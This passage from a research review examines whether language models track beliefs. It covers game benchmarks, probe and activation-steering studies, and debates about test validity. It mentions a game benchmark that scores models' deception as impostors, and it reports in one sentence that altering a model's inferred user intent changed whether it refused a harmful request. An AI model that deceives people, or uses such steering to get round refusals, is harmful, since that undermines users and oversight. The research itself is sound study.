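The comparison with people is only approximate. The 40 participants had all passed two simple trial tasks, which raised the human score, and they dragged objects around a screen, whereas the models issued written commands. GPT-5 was less consistent than people across settings that differed only in the names of the people, places and things. Both people and models were worse at creating false beliefs than true ones. To create a true belief, the player has to make sure somebody sees what happens, but a false belief also requires hiding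 something from them.

A third test, from Liang and Nakamura's (2026) *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue*, extends the format of DynToM, in which characters change over five scenes. The model plays one of four people in a group and tries to improve another's state of mind, for instance by making them more hopeful without upsetting the other two.

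People averaged 76.6% and the nine models 22.4%, but the models were old. The best, GPT-4o, scored 48.9%. DeepSeek-V2 scored 4.2%, which is so low that unusable replies may partly explain it. The models pick their lines from a list, so the test does not measure whether they could write them. GPT-4o was much better at choosing what to say (62% to 77%, depending on the mental state) than at answering questions about how and why those words would affect people (33% to 41%).

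### Games with secrets

Board games with hidden information seem a natural way to test functional theory of mind, since each player has to act on what the others know. In Decrypto, a player gives clues to a secret code. The clues have to be clear enough for a teammate who knows the four keywords to work out the code, but obscure enough that an opponent who overhears them can't.

Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, found that language models did worse than people on important measures of play, and worse than simple programs that only compare the meanings of words. These programs don't track who knows what, so a player can do fairly well at Decrypto without theory of mind. A language model's poor result might come from choosing clumsy clues rather than from weak theory of mind.

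To test theory of mind more directly, Lupu and colleagues built versions of two classic psychology experiments into the game. The leading reasoning models of the time did significantly worse on these than older models. The summary for general readers of *The Decrypto Benchmark* compares the models' failures to those of children under five. This comparison is limited, because the same models could do many things that no child of five can. The results fit with SimpleToM, where o1 did worse than o1-preview, and suggest that training a model to reason about problems does not automatically improve its reasoning about people.

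Wins, like losses, can give a misleading picture of a model's skill. In the game Among Us, a few impostors hide among the crew, who try to identify them and vote them out. Mirakhor (2026) collected more than 8,700 games played by models from 21 families, and asked the players at fixed points during meetings what they believed. Ratings based on wins were a good measure of how well a model detected impostors, but not of how well it deceived others as an impostor, because a model could win without fooling anybody.

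Asking players for their beliefs during the game lets researchers compare what players think with what they do. *AVCORP* (2026) does something similar with Avalon, in which three good players, one of them an investigator, try to identify two evil ones over at most five rounds. The test records how suspicious the investigator is of the other players and what the other players seem to believe, and then records what the investigator says aloud. If the investigator accuses the wrong person, researchers can check whether the suspicion was wrong or the investigator failed to act on it.

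### Unused inferences or missing skills?

One explanation for the gap is that a model infers what someone knows but doesn't use that inference unless something prompts it to. Another is that acting well also requires skills that questions about beliefs don't test, such as planning.

Gu and colleagues provide the best evidence for the first explanation. They asked three models about Mary's behaviour again, this time including each model's earlier answer about what she knew. For comparison, they also asked the models to think step by step.

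| Model and question | No help | Step by step | Reminded of its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, behaviour | 49.5% | 62.8% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.1-405B, behaviour | 58.2% | 57.2% | 89.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaviour | 67.0% | 77.2% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4o, judgement | 15.3% | 39.2% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1-405B, judgement | 10.0% | 35.2% | 25.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgement | 24.9% | 39.4% | 84.1% |

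The reminder contained only information the models could work out themselves, yet it removed most of their mistakes about behaviour. It also indicated that Mary's knowledge was relevant. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference, so such a cue seems to work only when it is specific.

Step-by-step reasoning helped less because the models often reasoned about the wrong things. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned at some length that the neighbour would put safety first and stay away, but its reasoning didn't address how the neighbour could know about the snake.

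Even with the reminder, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B judged most of the behaviour wrongly, so they needed something more. When Gu and colleagues combined the reminder with reasoning instructions tailored to the task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 97.1%, but that prompt supplied much of the reasoning.

The rock, paper, scissors results fit the second explanation better. Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3-70B the opponent's next move, so it had nothing left to infer. To play perfectly, it only had to pick the move that beats the opponent's. Its regret fell from 0.44 to 0.24, still about three times that of the simple learning program. When they also told it to maximise its reward and left the table of points out of the prompt, its regret fell to 0.10. They think the model struggled to reason over such a long input, which seems more likely than a special difficulty in acting on beliefs.

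A third possibility is that the inference itself goes wrong once a model has to act. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) had pairs of models try to settle on the same answer without agreeing on it beforehand, while varying what each knew about the other's information. Only the strongest models managed this reliably. The reasoning of the others showed that they mostly failed by treating something only one player knew as known to both. Such a model has formed a wrong belief about its partner rather than ignored a correct one, although it might well have answered a direct question correctly.

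To separate these explanations, researchers need to ask about the same beliefs in both forms. Slater and colleagues rewrote each of their tasks as a story in which the goal had already been achieved, then asked a set of questions about who believed what. A model passed a set only if it answered every question correctly. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of bringing about a false belief were about an eighth of the odds of passing the matching questions. At that ratio, a model that passed 90% of the question sets would achieve about 54% of the goals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore had serious difficulty planning and carrying out the moves.

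In Slater and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 showed no clear difference between answering questions about beliefs and acting on them, though it failed more than a fifth of the false-belief tasks when it had to act. On SimpleToM, however, its score fell from 98.5% to 64.4% when the question changed from what Mary knew to what she would do. The most likely reason is that Slater and colleagues' instructions name the relevant beliefs, while the question about Mary's next move does not mention what she knows. For GPT-5, at least, the harder part seems to be noticing that someone's beliefs are relevant.

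## What happens inside a model when it tracks someone's beliefs?

Researchers often can't tell from a model's answers whether it failed to work out what someone knew or worked it out but didn't use it. Some therefore examine the calculations the model performs between reading a text and answering. This requires access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so nearly all of this work is on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights.

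### Reading information and changing it

A language model converts each token of a text into a long list of numbers, then adjusts these numbers in each of dozens of layers. The adjusted numbers are the model's activations. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The activations at the last token can therefore carry information from the whole text, and the model uses them to compute the next token.

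A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from the activations. For example, they could record a model's activations on several hundred versions of the trip chat, with Ben present for the budget news in half of them. They could then train a probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also works on new chats, the activations contain information about whether Ben heard the news.

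The model might still not use that information. A chat that Ben leaves contains the words "Ben has left", and the activations can retain a trace of those words that doesn't influence the answer. An intervention tests for influence by changing activations while the model runs. Researchers could copy some activations from a chat in which Ben heard the news into one in which he didn't. If the model's answer about what Ben believes the budget to be then changes from €3,000 to €2,000, the copied activations affect that answer. A good study also includes random changes of the same size, because any large enough disturbance can alter an answer.

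### Oat milk and almond milk

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used both methods on two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The stories came from BigToM. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", then trained probes on every attention head to predict whether the statement was true and whether the character believed it.

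In Mistral-7B, many attention heads carried information about what was true. Probes on most heads predicted what Noor believed no better than chance, but probes on a small group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

The intervention pushed the activations of the most informative heads towards the pattern for false statements that the character believes. Chance is 50% for a single version.

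| Model and condition | Character sees the change | Character misses it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unchanged | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, random push | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, unchanged | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, random push | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Steering made Mistral-7B much better at telling the two versions apart, and the random push had no effect, so the activations evidently matter to its answers. But DeepSeek-7B got both versions right about as often after steering as before. It did better when the character had missed the change and worse when she had seen it, so steering seems mainly to have made it more likely to answer as if she were mistaken.

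Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, applied the same approach to models that take video as well as text. Their test, GridToM, has 1,296 short videos in which two figures move among three rooms and a closed door blocks the view. In LLaVA-Next-Video, many attention heads from the middle layers onwards distinguished correct accounts of a figure's perspective and belief from incorrect ones. Steering the most informative heads improved the model's answers without retraining. However, some incorrect accounts had the wrong perspective and others the wrong conclusion, so a probe could have succeeded partly by detecting a mismatch between the video and the text.

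Li and colleagues think the information lasted into the final layers because their grid world was simple. In *Video-Only ToM* (2026), the heads most sensitive to theory-of-mind tasks were in the middle layers, and the signal faded in later layers.

### How a model retrieves what Bob believes

These experiments located information about beliefs but did not explain how a model gets from the story to the answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces that whole process in Llama-3-70B and reports similar results in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B.

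In one of the paper's stories, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must say what Bob believes the bottle contains. According to the paper, it finds the answer in four steps.

1. **It numbers things by order of appearance.** Bob is the first character, the bottle the first object and beer the first drink. Carla, the cup and coffee are the second of each.
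2. **It binds them together.** The model copies the marks for "first character" and "first object" to the activations at the word "beer", which also hold beer's own mark, "first drink".
3. **It finds the right drink.** The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so the model carries copies of their marks to the last token before the answer. Attention heads match these with the copies at "beer" and retrieve the mark "first drink".
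4. **It retrieves the word.** The model uses "first drink" to find the same place in the story again, and this time brings back the word "beer".

The researchers call steps 3 and 4 "lookbacks." In each, the model puts one copy of a mark beside information it may need later and another copy where it needs that information. This suits a program that reads the story before the question.

The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment with an odd result. It uses two stories, each followed by a question about what Carla believes is in the cup. In the story above, the answer is coffee, the second drink. In the other story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer is tea, the first drink. The researchers copied the activations at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story.

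When they copied the activations after layer 56 of Llama-3-70B, the model answered "tea", so it had already retrieved the word by then. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both questions. But if the copied activations meant "the first drink", beer is what the model should find in the story it was reading. We would not expect this answer from a model that simply associated Carla with a particular drink.

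### When one character can see the other

In the original story, Bob knows nothing about the cup, so the correct answer to what he believes it contains is "unknown". In a version where Bob can observe Carla's actions but she can't observe his, he should believe that the cup contains coffee, while Carla still has no belief about the bottle.

Prakash and colleagues propose that the model assigns a distinct mark to the sentence about who can see whom. As the model processes the question, it uses a copy of that mark to retrieve information about Carla, so it can answer about Bob as if he knew what she knows.

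The researchers tested this by copying activations from a story in which the character could see into one in which he couldn't. Replacing the activations at the visibility sentence changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink, but only between layers 10 and 23. Replacing those at the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. In the layers between, neither replacement worked alone, but both together did. A lookback would behave this way, because changing only one copy of a mark leaves it with nothing to match. Exactly what the model retrieves about Carla is less certain, because in a story with two characters the information could concern only one other person.

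The prompt made the task easier than it would be in most conversations. It included the rule that characters believe only what they have done or could observe. The story also specified who could see whom, so the model had less to infer than GPT-4 did with the clear bag. Nothing in the restaurant changes once the containers are full, so Bob may not know what a container holds, but he can't have a false belief about it. The researchers report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM, where characters such as Noor do have false beliefs. They analysed only stories that the models got right, and smaller models often couldn't do the task.

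### Anna's blue cup and an old photograph

To track a false belief, a model must keep two answers available and choose between them. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models from three families (7 to 14 billion parameters) sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red."

The researchers found that the models store both colours in much the same way. A separate part of the activations, at the end of the question, determines which colour the model outputs. When they copied this part from a text about a different object in a different colour, the answer switched between Anna's colour and the real one every time, and never became the colour from the other text.

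A probe alone would have suggested the wrong place to look for how the model chooses between belief and fact. In one version of Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the colour word perfectly distinguished believed colours from actual ones. But replacing the part of those activations that controlled the reported colour affected answers about beliefs and facts almost equally, so the model was not using this part to choose between them.

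None of this requires components that deal only with minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, compared three kinds of outdated information:

- Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and its owner then moves it to Juniper Lane.
- A photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves.
- A Python program copies a list, then changes the original.

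Alice's belief, the photograph and the copied list all keep the old value. In Qwen2.5-14B, largely the same attention heads in the middle layers registered this in all three cases, and other heads in later layers then retrieved the answer. On questions about beliefs, an intervention derived from the photograph stories shifted the model's preference towards the other location by 23.2 units on its internal scale, compared with 20.9 for one derived from the belief stories and 15.6 for one derived from code.

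The overlap was incomplete, since on the code questions the push derived from beliefs had only 36% of the effect of the one derived from code. Sahin and colleagues don't rule out further components specific to beliefs. People seem to have something similar, since one region of the human brain responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Whether a general mechanism like this amounts to a theory of mind is a separate dispute, but such a mechanism would help explain why assistants make such similar mistakes with users' changed requests and with plain lists of changing values.

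### Stopping at the wrong person

Nested beliefs are harder to study because a question can look more complicated than it is. Suppose someone asks where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched together as it was moved, that one event settles the answer. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts how many different events a reader needs to answer each question. Only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM needed four, so GPT-5.4's perfect score there with RecToM is little evidence of how well it handles questions that do.

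In a new test called HopToM, every layer of belief depends on a different event. When asked directly, GPT-6 Sol got 92% of the first-order questions right and 32.5% of the fourth-order ones. People got only 6.7% of the fourth-order questions right, though they could not reread the stories.

The researchers then looked for the source of the errors in two open-weight models from 2025 and 2026, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4-31B. They blocked the models from using individual paragraphs of a story, one at a time. When a model answered correctly, blocking the paragraph with the decisive event cut the probability of its answer by a factor of more than 100,000. Blocking paragraphs that settled only the earlier steps in the chain had a much smaller effect.

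Many wrong answers would have been correct for a shorter question with fewer nested beliefs, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is. These made up 75% of Gemma's fourth-order errors and 50% of Qwen's. In such cases, the paragraph that contained the answer to the shorter question usually had the largest effect (81% of the time for Gemma and 90% for Qwen). The models had retrieved evidence from the story for the wrong perspective.

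### What a model infers about its user

An assistant also has to form some idea of the person it is talking to. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B. The best probes were 94% to 98% accurate on conversations written by language models playing such users.

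*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier that only counted words and short strings of letters did almost as well as the probes, scoring 91% to 98% without using a language model's activations. The role-played users' wording was enough to classify most of them, so the probes' accuracy can't establish that LLaMa2Chat had formed a representation of them.

Interventions on the model's activations are better evidence. Chen and colleagues shifted the activations towards one kind of user or another, and GPT-4 correctly identified which reply was for which user on 93% to 100% of the 30 questions for each attribute. In one case, the chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after a shift towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

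The probes that identified the attributes most accurately were not the best for changing the replies. For gender, one kind of probe was 94% accurate, and using its direction changed the replies as intended 80% of the time. Another kind was 91% accurate but succeeded 93% of the time.

Nineteen people also chatted with the model while a dashboard displayed the probes' readings. After six turns, the dashboard identified 78% of their attributes correctly. One man saw that it listed him as a woman while the chatbot was suggesting dresses. The probe had apparently detected the model's mistaken assumption about his gender.

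What a user wants may change during a conversation, unlike her age. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked for a sender's purpose in single messages. For example, someone shares a birdhouse she has made and wants either recognition or blunt criticism. The two versions of her message have different openings but end with the same few sentences. In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe distinguished the two purposes perfectly, even with openings that were not in its training data, while a word-counting classifier did no better than chance.

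Yet the model respected the wish for recognition only 65% of the time, and otherwise offered feedback that nobody had asked for. Its activations contained what the user wanted, but its replies often didn't reflect it, much as SimpleToM suggested from behavior alone. Steering raised the figure to 98%, and an explicit instruction raised it to 93%, but a vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%.

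Only three of the six models that Kwon steered had a marked gap of this kind. The steering was also crude, and in one model it reduced feedback to people who *had* asked for criticism from 77% to 7%. Kwon shows that the steered direction differs from one that tracks whether a reply contains feedback, but for those users the effect was much like suppressing feedback directly.

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) found that changing what a model had inferred about a user's intent could change whether it refused the same harmful request.

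### Longer conversations and changing intentions

Some of these abilities seem to come from general training on text, before developers turn a model into an assistant. Kwon's probes worked about equally well on two models without that further training. *Mechanist* (2026) followed Pythia-1B, a small open model, through training and found that the model formed attention heads for handling beliefs as it developed the corresponding abilities.

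There is much less evidence about how the systems most people use track beliefs. The largest model in these studies is Llama-3.1-405B, from 2024. For closed models such as GPT-6 Sol, outside researchers can generally study only the answers. The stories are also short. HopToM's include several changes of belief, but the restaurant story is three sentences long, and Sahin and colleagues did not test beliefs that change more than once. The conversations used for the user dashboard averaged 7.5 turns, but the probes targeted attributes that stay fixed.

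None of these studies examined how a model internally tracks a person's intention as it changes. A swap like the one with beer and tea could begin to test this. In one chat, Ana wants to go to the beach, then changes her mind to the mountains, and the question is what she wants now. In another, she wants a lake and then a city, and the question is what she wanted first. Researchers could copy the activations at the last token of the second chat into the first. If the answer changed from "mountains" to "beach", the model would appear to track the order of her wishes and use it to look up the earlier one. If it changed to "lake", the copied activations would have carried only the word itself. Researchers could run the same swap on a hotel's old and new prices to see whether the model handles a person's wishes differently from other facts that change.

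## Does good performance show a theory of mind?

Researchers can agree on every test score and still disagree about whether language models have a theory of mind. Some require only that a model reliably give the answers people would give. Others also want evidence that the model produces those answers from one coherent account of how minds work. Many who study how people use computers care less about this question than about whether an assistant understands its users well enough to help them.

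### The same answers or the same reasoning?

Hu, Sosa and Ullman, in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, attribute much of the dispute to an ambiguity in what researchers are asking. A person who sees a colleague patting her pockets outside a locked office infers a mental state, M, from this by some mental process, f. A language model that reads about the same action arrives at a mental state, M′, by its own process, f′. Researchers could be asking whether M′ is the same as M or whether f′ is the same as f.

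"The model has a theory of mind" can therefore mean that the model's answers match people's, or that it also uses the computation people use. It can also mean that this shared computation is a real theory, a general account of how mental states cause behaviour that can be used to infer mental states from behaviour. People who say models have a theory of mind and people who deny it can both be right, because most of the positive evidence concerns answers, while most of the negative evidence, such as the altered false-belief stories, comes from attempts to find out what computation the model uses.

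Hu, Sosa and Ullman use the mirror test to illustrate the danger of relying on answers. In the test, an animal or a child sees its reflection with a red dot on its forehead, and touching its own forehead counts as recognising itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but its success would not make the test useless for children.

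The robot is a good argument against trusting a single test, but a weaker one against judging by behaviour in general, because its rule would fail if the dot were on its knee. People credit a colleague with understanding others because she shows it in many different situations, without ever inspecting her computations. Riemer and colleagues report that machine-learning researchers mostly take this practical view, holding that if a model predicts people well, it doesn't matter in practice whether it uses a theory of mind to do so.

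It is also hard to require that a model use the same computation as people, because psychologists don't agree on what that computation is. People may apply a theory, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or recognise a mental state directly from visible cues. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, also question whether a model should have to work like a person at all. They judge a method by how general and flexible it is. A network that learned a general method of addition could add even if its method differed from the human one, but a table of memorised sums would not count because it would be useless for new numbers.

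In research on models' internal workings, Sahin and colleagues found that a model used largely the same machinery for outdated beliefs, photographs and lists. Lookbacks also seem to be a general way of retrieving information. People probably do something at least partly different. On Millière and Rathkopf's view, this difference counts against the models only if their machinery fails in new situations. These experiments cannot settle whether it does, because their stories were short and regular.

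*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* argues that human-level scores show only mimicry, because simulating a mind differs from having experiences. But a model could in principle work out what Ben believes without having experiences of its own, so whether it has them is a separate question.

### Fruit, films and a causal model

A person with a causal model of minds knows that beliefs and desires make people act. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* contrasts this causal theory of mind with an associative one, which predicts behaviour from cues without representing its causes. The difference matters most when someone wants to change what another person does. If the assistant can work out that Ben is asking for the beach hotel partly because he believes there is €3,000 to spend, it can also predict that telling him about the budget cut may change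 his mind.

Muchovej and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o has a causal model of this kind, even if it differs from a person's. They looked for coherence, abstractness and consistency.

A coherent model of the mind combines beliefs, desires and effort systematically. In the first test, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o received all 243 combinations of what Jason likes, what he believes is in each container and what is really there, and predicted which one he would open. If Jason is sensible, he will walk to the basket only when he thinks it holds something he likes and the box doesn't.

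GPT-4o's predictions agreed better with this rule than with simpler rules that ignored beliefs, desires or the walk. The test was fairly easy because a sensible Jason chooses the box 85% of the time, but GPT-4o's predictions also agreed better with this rule than with one that always predicted the box.

An abstract model should work just as well on the same problem in a different setting. The second test replaced the containers with two films at a festival, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and replaced the fruit with action and romance. Muchovej and colleagues also had GPT-4o reason backwards, for example by inferring Jason's beliefs from his choice and what he likes. The table shows the correlation between its answers in the two settings, with 1 being perfect.

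| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between fruit and films |
|---|---|
| What Jason will do | 0.48 |
| What he believes | 0.78 |
| What he likes | 0.18 |
| What he believes and likes | 0.39 |

A model is consistent if its predictions of behaviour fit its inferences about mental states. Suppose Jason crosses the room and GPT-4o infers that he dislikes apples. If it is then told that Jason dislikes apples, with everything else the same, it should predict that he crosses the room. GPT-4o could be wrong about Jason and still pass this check. Muchovej and colleagues also ran a stricter check, using Bayes' rule to calculate what GPT-4o's inferences should have been, given its own predictions. GPT-4o fell short on both checks in both settings, and they conclude that it had no unified set of principles connecting mental states to behaviour.

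The comparison between settings is less exact than the paper suggests. Jason can take an apple from a box of apples and oranges and leave the oranges, but he can't separate the action from the romance in a film that combines them. Someone who dislikes romance might reasonably wait for a pure action film, although under the corresponding rule for fruit he should take the nearer option.

This could lower the correlation considerably. There are 27 combinations of beliefs and tastes, and a sensible Jason crosses the room in four of them. If he also waits whenever the early film mixes in a genre he dislikes and the later one doesn't, he waits for the later film in six. Perfect predictions would then have a correlation of only 0.78 between the two settings. If Jason also waits for a film that combines two genres he likes, the figure falls to 0.64. GPT-4o's 0.48 is still lower, but by much less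 than a comparison with 1 suggests. The inconsistency within each setting is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the two settings being equivalent.

### Would newer models pass, and would people?

Muchovej and colleagues tested only the May 2024 release of GPT-4o. They expect other models to perform similarly, because language models have trouble inferring causes from statistical patterns, but they accept that a later model might develop a theory of mind. GPT-5's inconsistent answers about Mary and the mouldy crisps suggest that the problem persisted after GPT-4o.

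Results from games are more favourable. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), people and models played a version of rock, paper, scissors against three kinds of computer opponent. The simplest didn't model the other player, the next predicted the player's moves, and the most sophisticated also took into account that the player might be predicting *its* moves. To do well, a player has to think one step further than the opponent.

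GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three opponents, and its choices fitted the right depth of reasoning each time. People clearly adapted only to the simplest opponent. But they had three seconds per move, while GPT-5 had a written record of the earlier rounds. The analysis of reasoning depth also left out the 45% of rounds in which a player's choices didn't clearly fit one depth.

The study's other game shows how a model's score can rise without an improvement in its theory of mind. The player is an employee who can work or shirk, and a computer employer decides whether to inspect. When Sohail and colleagues told DeepSeek's chat model to predict the employer's choice before making its own, its average payoff per round rose from 0.36 to 0.50, although its predictions were no better than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more with this instruction, although its predictions were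 worse than chance. Without the instruction, DeepSeek had shirked in almost 99% of rounds, which an employer that adapts can easily exploit. The instruction probably helped by making DeepSeek's behaviour more varied.

Muchovej and colleagues report no human results, so their study doesn't show whether people would pass. The maze experiments, in which people's guesses closely matched planning run backwards, give some reason to think people would do well on consistency. But those guesses were averages, which hide individual inconsistencies, and someone who answered hundreds of nearly identical questions about Jason would surely make mistakes. Muchovej and colleagues expected near-perfect correlations from anything with a theory of mind. Until people are tested against that standard, GPT-4o's failure to meet it can't count as a difference from people.

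### What would help the user?

*Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs* (2025) argues that psychologists' tests already had theoretical and practical problems when used on people, and that using them on language models makes these problems worse. It proposes evaluating models in continuing interactions, with attention to what users need, prefer and experience. In such interactions, the user is also forming a picture of what the assistant knows and can do, and both may have to revise their understanding of each other.

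This criticism fits the finding by Gong and colleagues that better scores on stories mostly brought no improvement in live tasks. User satisfaction is the right measure for someone choosing an assistant, but it shows little about why the assistant succeeds or whether it has a theory of mind. An assistant may serve Ana very well by keeping a tidy list of requests, without any idea of what she thinks, while one that understands her perfectly may annoy her by pointing out that her plan is unfair to Ben.

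In *Doing Things with Words*, Lombardi and Lenci (2025) tried to connect understanding with action more directly. In one scene, a speaker asks "Can you open the window?" when the window's handle is broken. The best response depends on who knows this. If only the listener knows, she should tell the speaker that the window won't open. If only the speaker knows, the listener will presumably try to open it. If both know, and each knows that the other knows, Lombardi and Lenci expect her to treat the words as a real question about whether the window will still open.

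They ran 200 such simulations, 40 for each of five arrangements of knowledge, using indirect requests, threats, irony and other nonliteral remarks. Each character had its own memory, and the model chose the character's next action from four options. Accuracy was low throughout, and telling the model what each character believed about the other's knowledge did not help. They conclude that earlier successes may have come from shallow statistical associations.

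The abstract attributes these results to GPT-4, but the model was GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from 2024. The design also makes the model's failures hard to interpret. Lombardi and Lenci adopt two conditions for a good test: it must require separating one's own mental state from someone else's, and no simpler process should be enough to pass. Separate memories help meet the first condition, but a simpler process can still be enough. A listener who knows that the handle is broken can say so without considering what the speaker knows, and one who doesn't know can try the window. A model that gets these versions wrong must have some other difficulty, perhaps in choosing between options that would each be sensible in some version of the scene.

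Lombardi and Lenci also had GPT-4o-mini describe the effects of each action and then rate how well those effects fitted the scene. Its average ratings never exceeded 2.11 out of 5. Lombardi and Lenci acknowledge that using a model to grade its own work is circular, and only two people checked the ratings.

### Do the tests measure what they should?

A test has construct validity if it measures what its designers want it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which applies this idea to language models, notes that scores should agree with scores on tests of similar abilities but not with scores on tests of different ones. Tests of theory of mind often don't agree with each other, as Gemma 3-27B's mixed results on OmniToM showed. Their scores need not agree closely if theory of mind has several parts, but then no single score can represent the whole ability.

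Many tests use conversations and answer keys that language models wrote. In *ToMATO* (2025), models play two characters and write a private thought to go with each remark, and that thought becomes the correct answer. A high score may therefore show only that one model can guess what another would write. One defence is that the writer of a scene can decide what a character thinks, which nobody can do for a real person. This works well for simple facts, such as whether a character was in the room, but less well for the reasons behind a feeling. A model's idea of a typical person may be wrong there, and human checkers may accept it because it sounds plausible.

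Many conversations also have more than one reasonable interpretation. The 2026 rerun of FANToM, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, includes the case in which Collin apparently mistakes Nina for Elena, and the official answer is doubtful. The broken window example is also ambiguous, since the speaker might be joking or might want the listener to try anyway. But ambiguity doesn't explain every failure. *CogToM* (2026) compared models' accuracy on each kind of task with how often two human experts agreed on the answers. Models were mostly more accurate where the experts agreed more often, but on some tasks the experts always agreed and the models averaged below 30%.

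Human baselines are often small. NegotiationToM's comes from three graduate students and DynToM's from ten. Samples that small can show that people are able to answer a question, but not how a model compares with people in general. Some studies use much larger samples, including Street and colleagues', which had more than 29,000 participants.

It also matters which people a model is compared with. In Kowalyshyn and Scheutz's recorded searches for coloured boxes, a person new to the task contradicted the official record of beliefs more often than o3-mini did in all six dialogues. In the first, the person averaged 0.73 contradictions per utterance and o3-mini averaged 0.17. This shows that people can disagree with the record too. It doesn't show that o3-mini is better at inferring beliefs, because someone who writes down more beliefs has more chances to contradict the record.

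Test conditions may also differ between people and models. Millière and Rathkopf describe a grammar experiment in which people had instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had none. People did better, but when another researcher gave the models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

Multiple-choice questions allow shortcuts. Hu, Sosa and Ullman give the example of Anne, who leaves her fork in the kitchen before Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly say that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there. Wrong options can also give the answer away, because people tend to make them shorter than the right one. *ToMATO* avoids this by taking its wrong options from the same character's thoughts at other points in the conversation. But a thought from two remarks earlier may still be on the character's mind, in which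 case the "wrong" option is also right.

Models can also learn patterns specific to a test. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) trained small models by rewarding correct answers. Those with up to 3 billion parameters became accurate while their written reasoning became very short. Ordinary training on examples, with no step-by-step reasoning required, often worked just as well. This suggests that a model can pass such tests without spelling out what each person believes. But a model may track beliefs in its activations without writing about them, and people seldom reason aloud about beliefs either. Swapping the locations, adding cases where the person's belief is true and requiring several matching answers are better safeguards than asking for an explanation.

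The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a second generation of tests with balanced questions that were not in the models' training data. Hu, Sosa and Ullman recommend using open models that stay fixed, to keep developers from "training away" such tests by updating a model on the questions it failed.

### What "rudimentary" could mean

There is no agreed definition of a rudimentary theory of mind. The criteria below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding, with examples from the trip chat.

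1. The model distinguishes what a person believes from what is true. It says that Ben believes the budget is €3,000 and that Chloé knows it is €2,000. It has to get both right.
2. It works out who knows what from the events. The chat shows that Ben left before Chloé's news, but no message says that he is unaware of it.
3. It follows changes. It can say what Ana wants now and what she wanted before, even if several other messages come after her change of mind.
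4. Its answers fit together. Having said that Ben believes there is €3,000, it predicts that he will consider a hotel at that price, and it can explain his choice by that belief.
5. It can do all this in unfamiliar settings, including long conversations and ones that don't resemble a classic test.
6. It uses what it has inferred without a reminder. When Ben asks for the beach hotel, it tells him what has changed before booking anything.

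The last criterion includes a step that most tests skip: deciding whether a situation calls for thinking about someone's mental states, and how many layers deep. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) separates this step from making the right inference. A model that is asked "What does Ben believe?" doesn't have to make that decision, because it is already built into the question.

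A reasonable minimum standard for a rudimentary theory of mind is that the model meets the first two criteria in short, newly written conversations. It should score clearly above chance on true and false beliefs separately and pass control questions about the facts. It need not match adults, since we don't expect young children to either. Someone who thinks a theory of mind must be a causal model would add the fourth criterion, and someone choosing an assistant might care most about the sixth.

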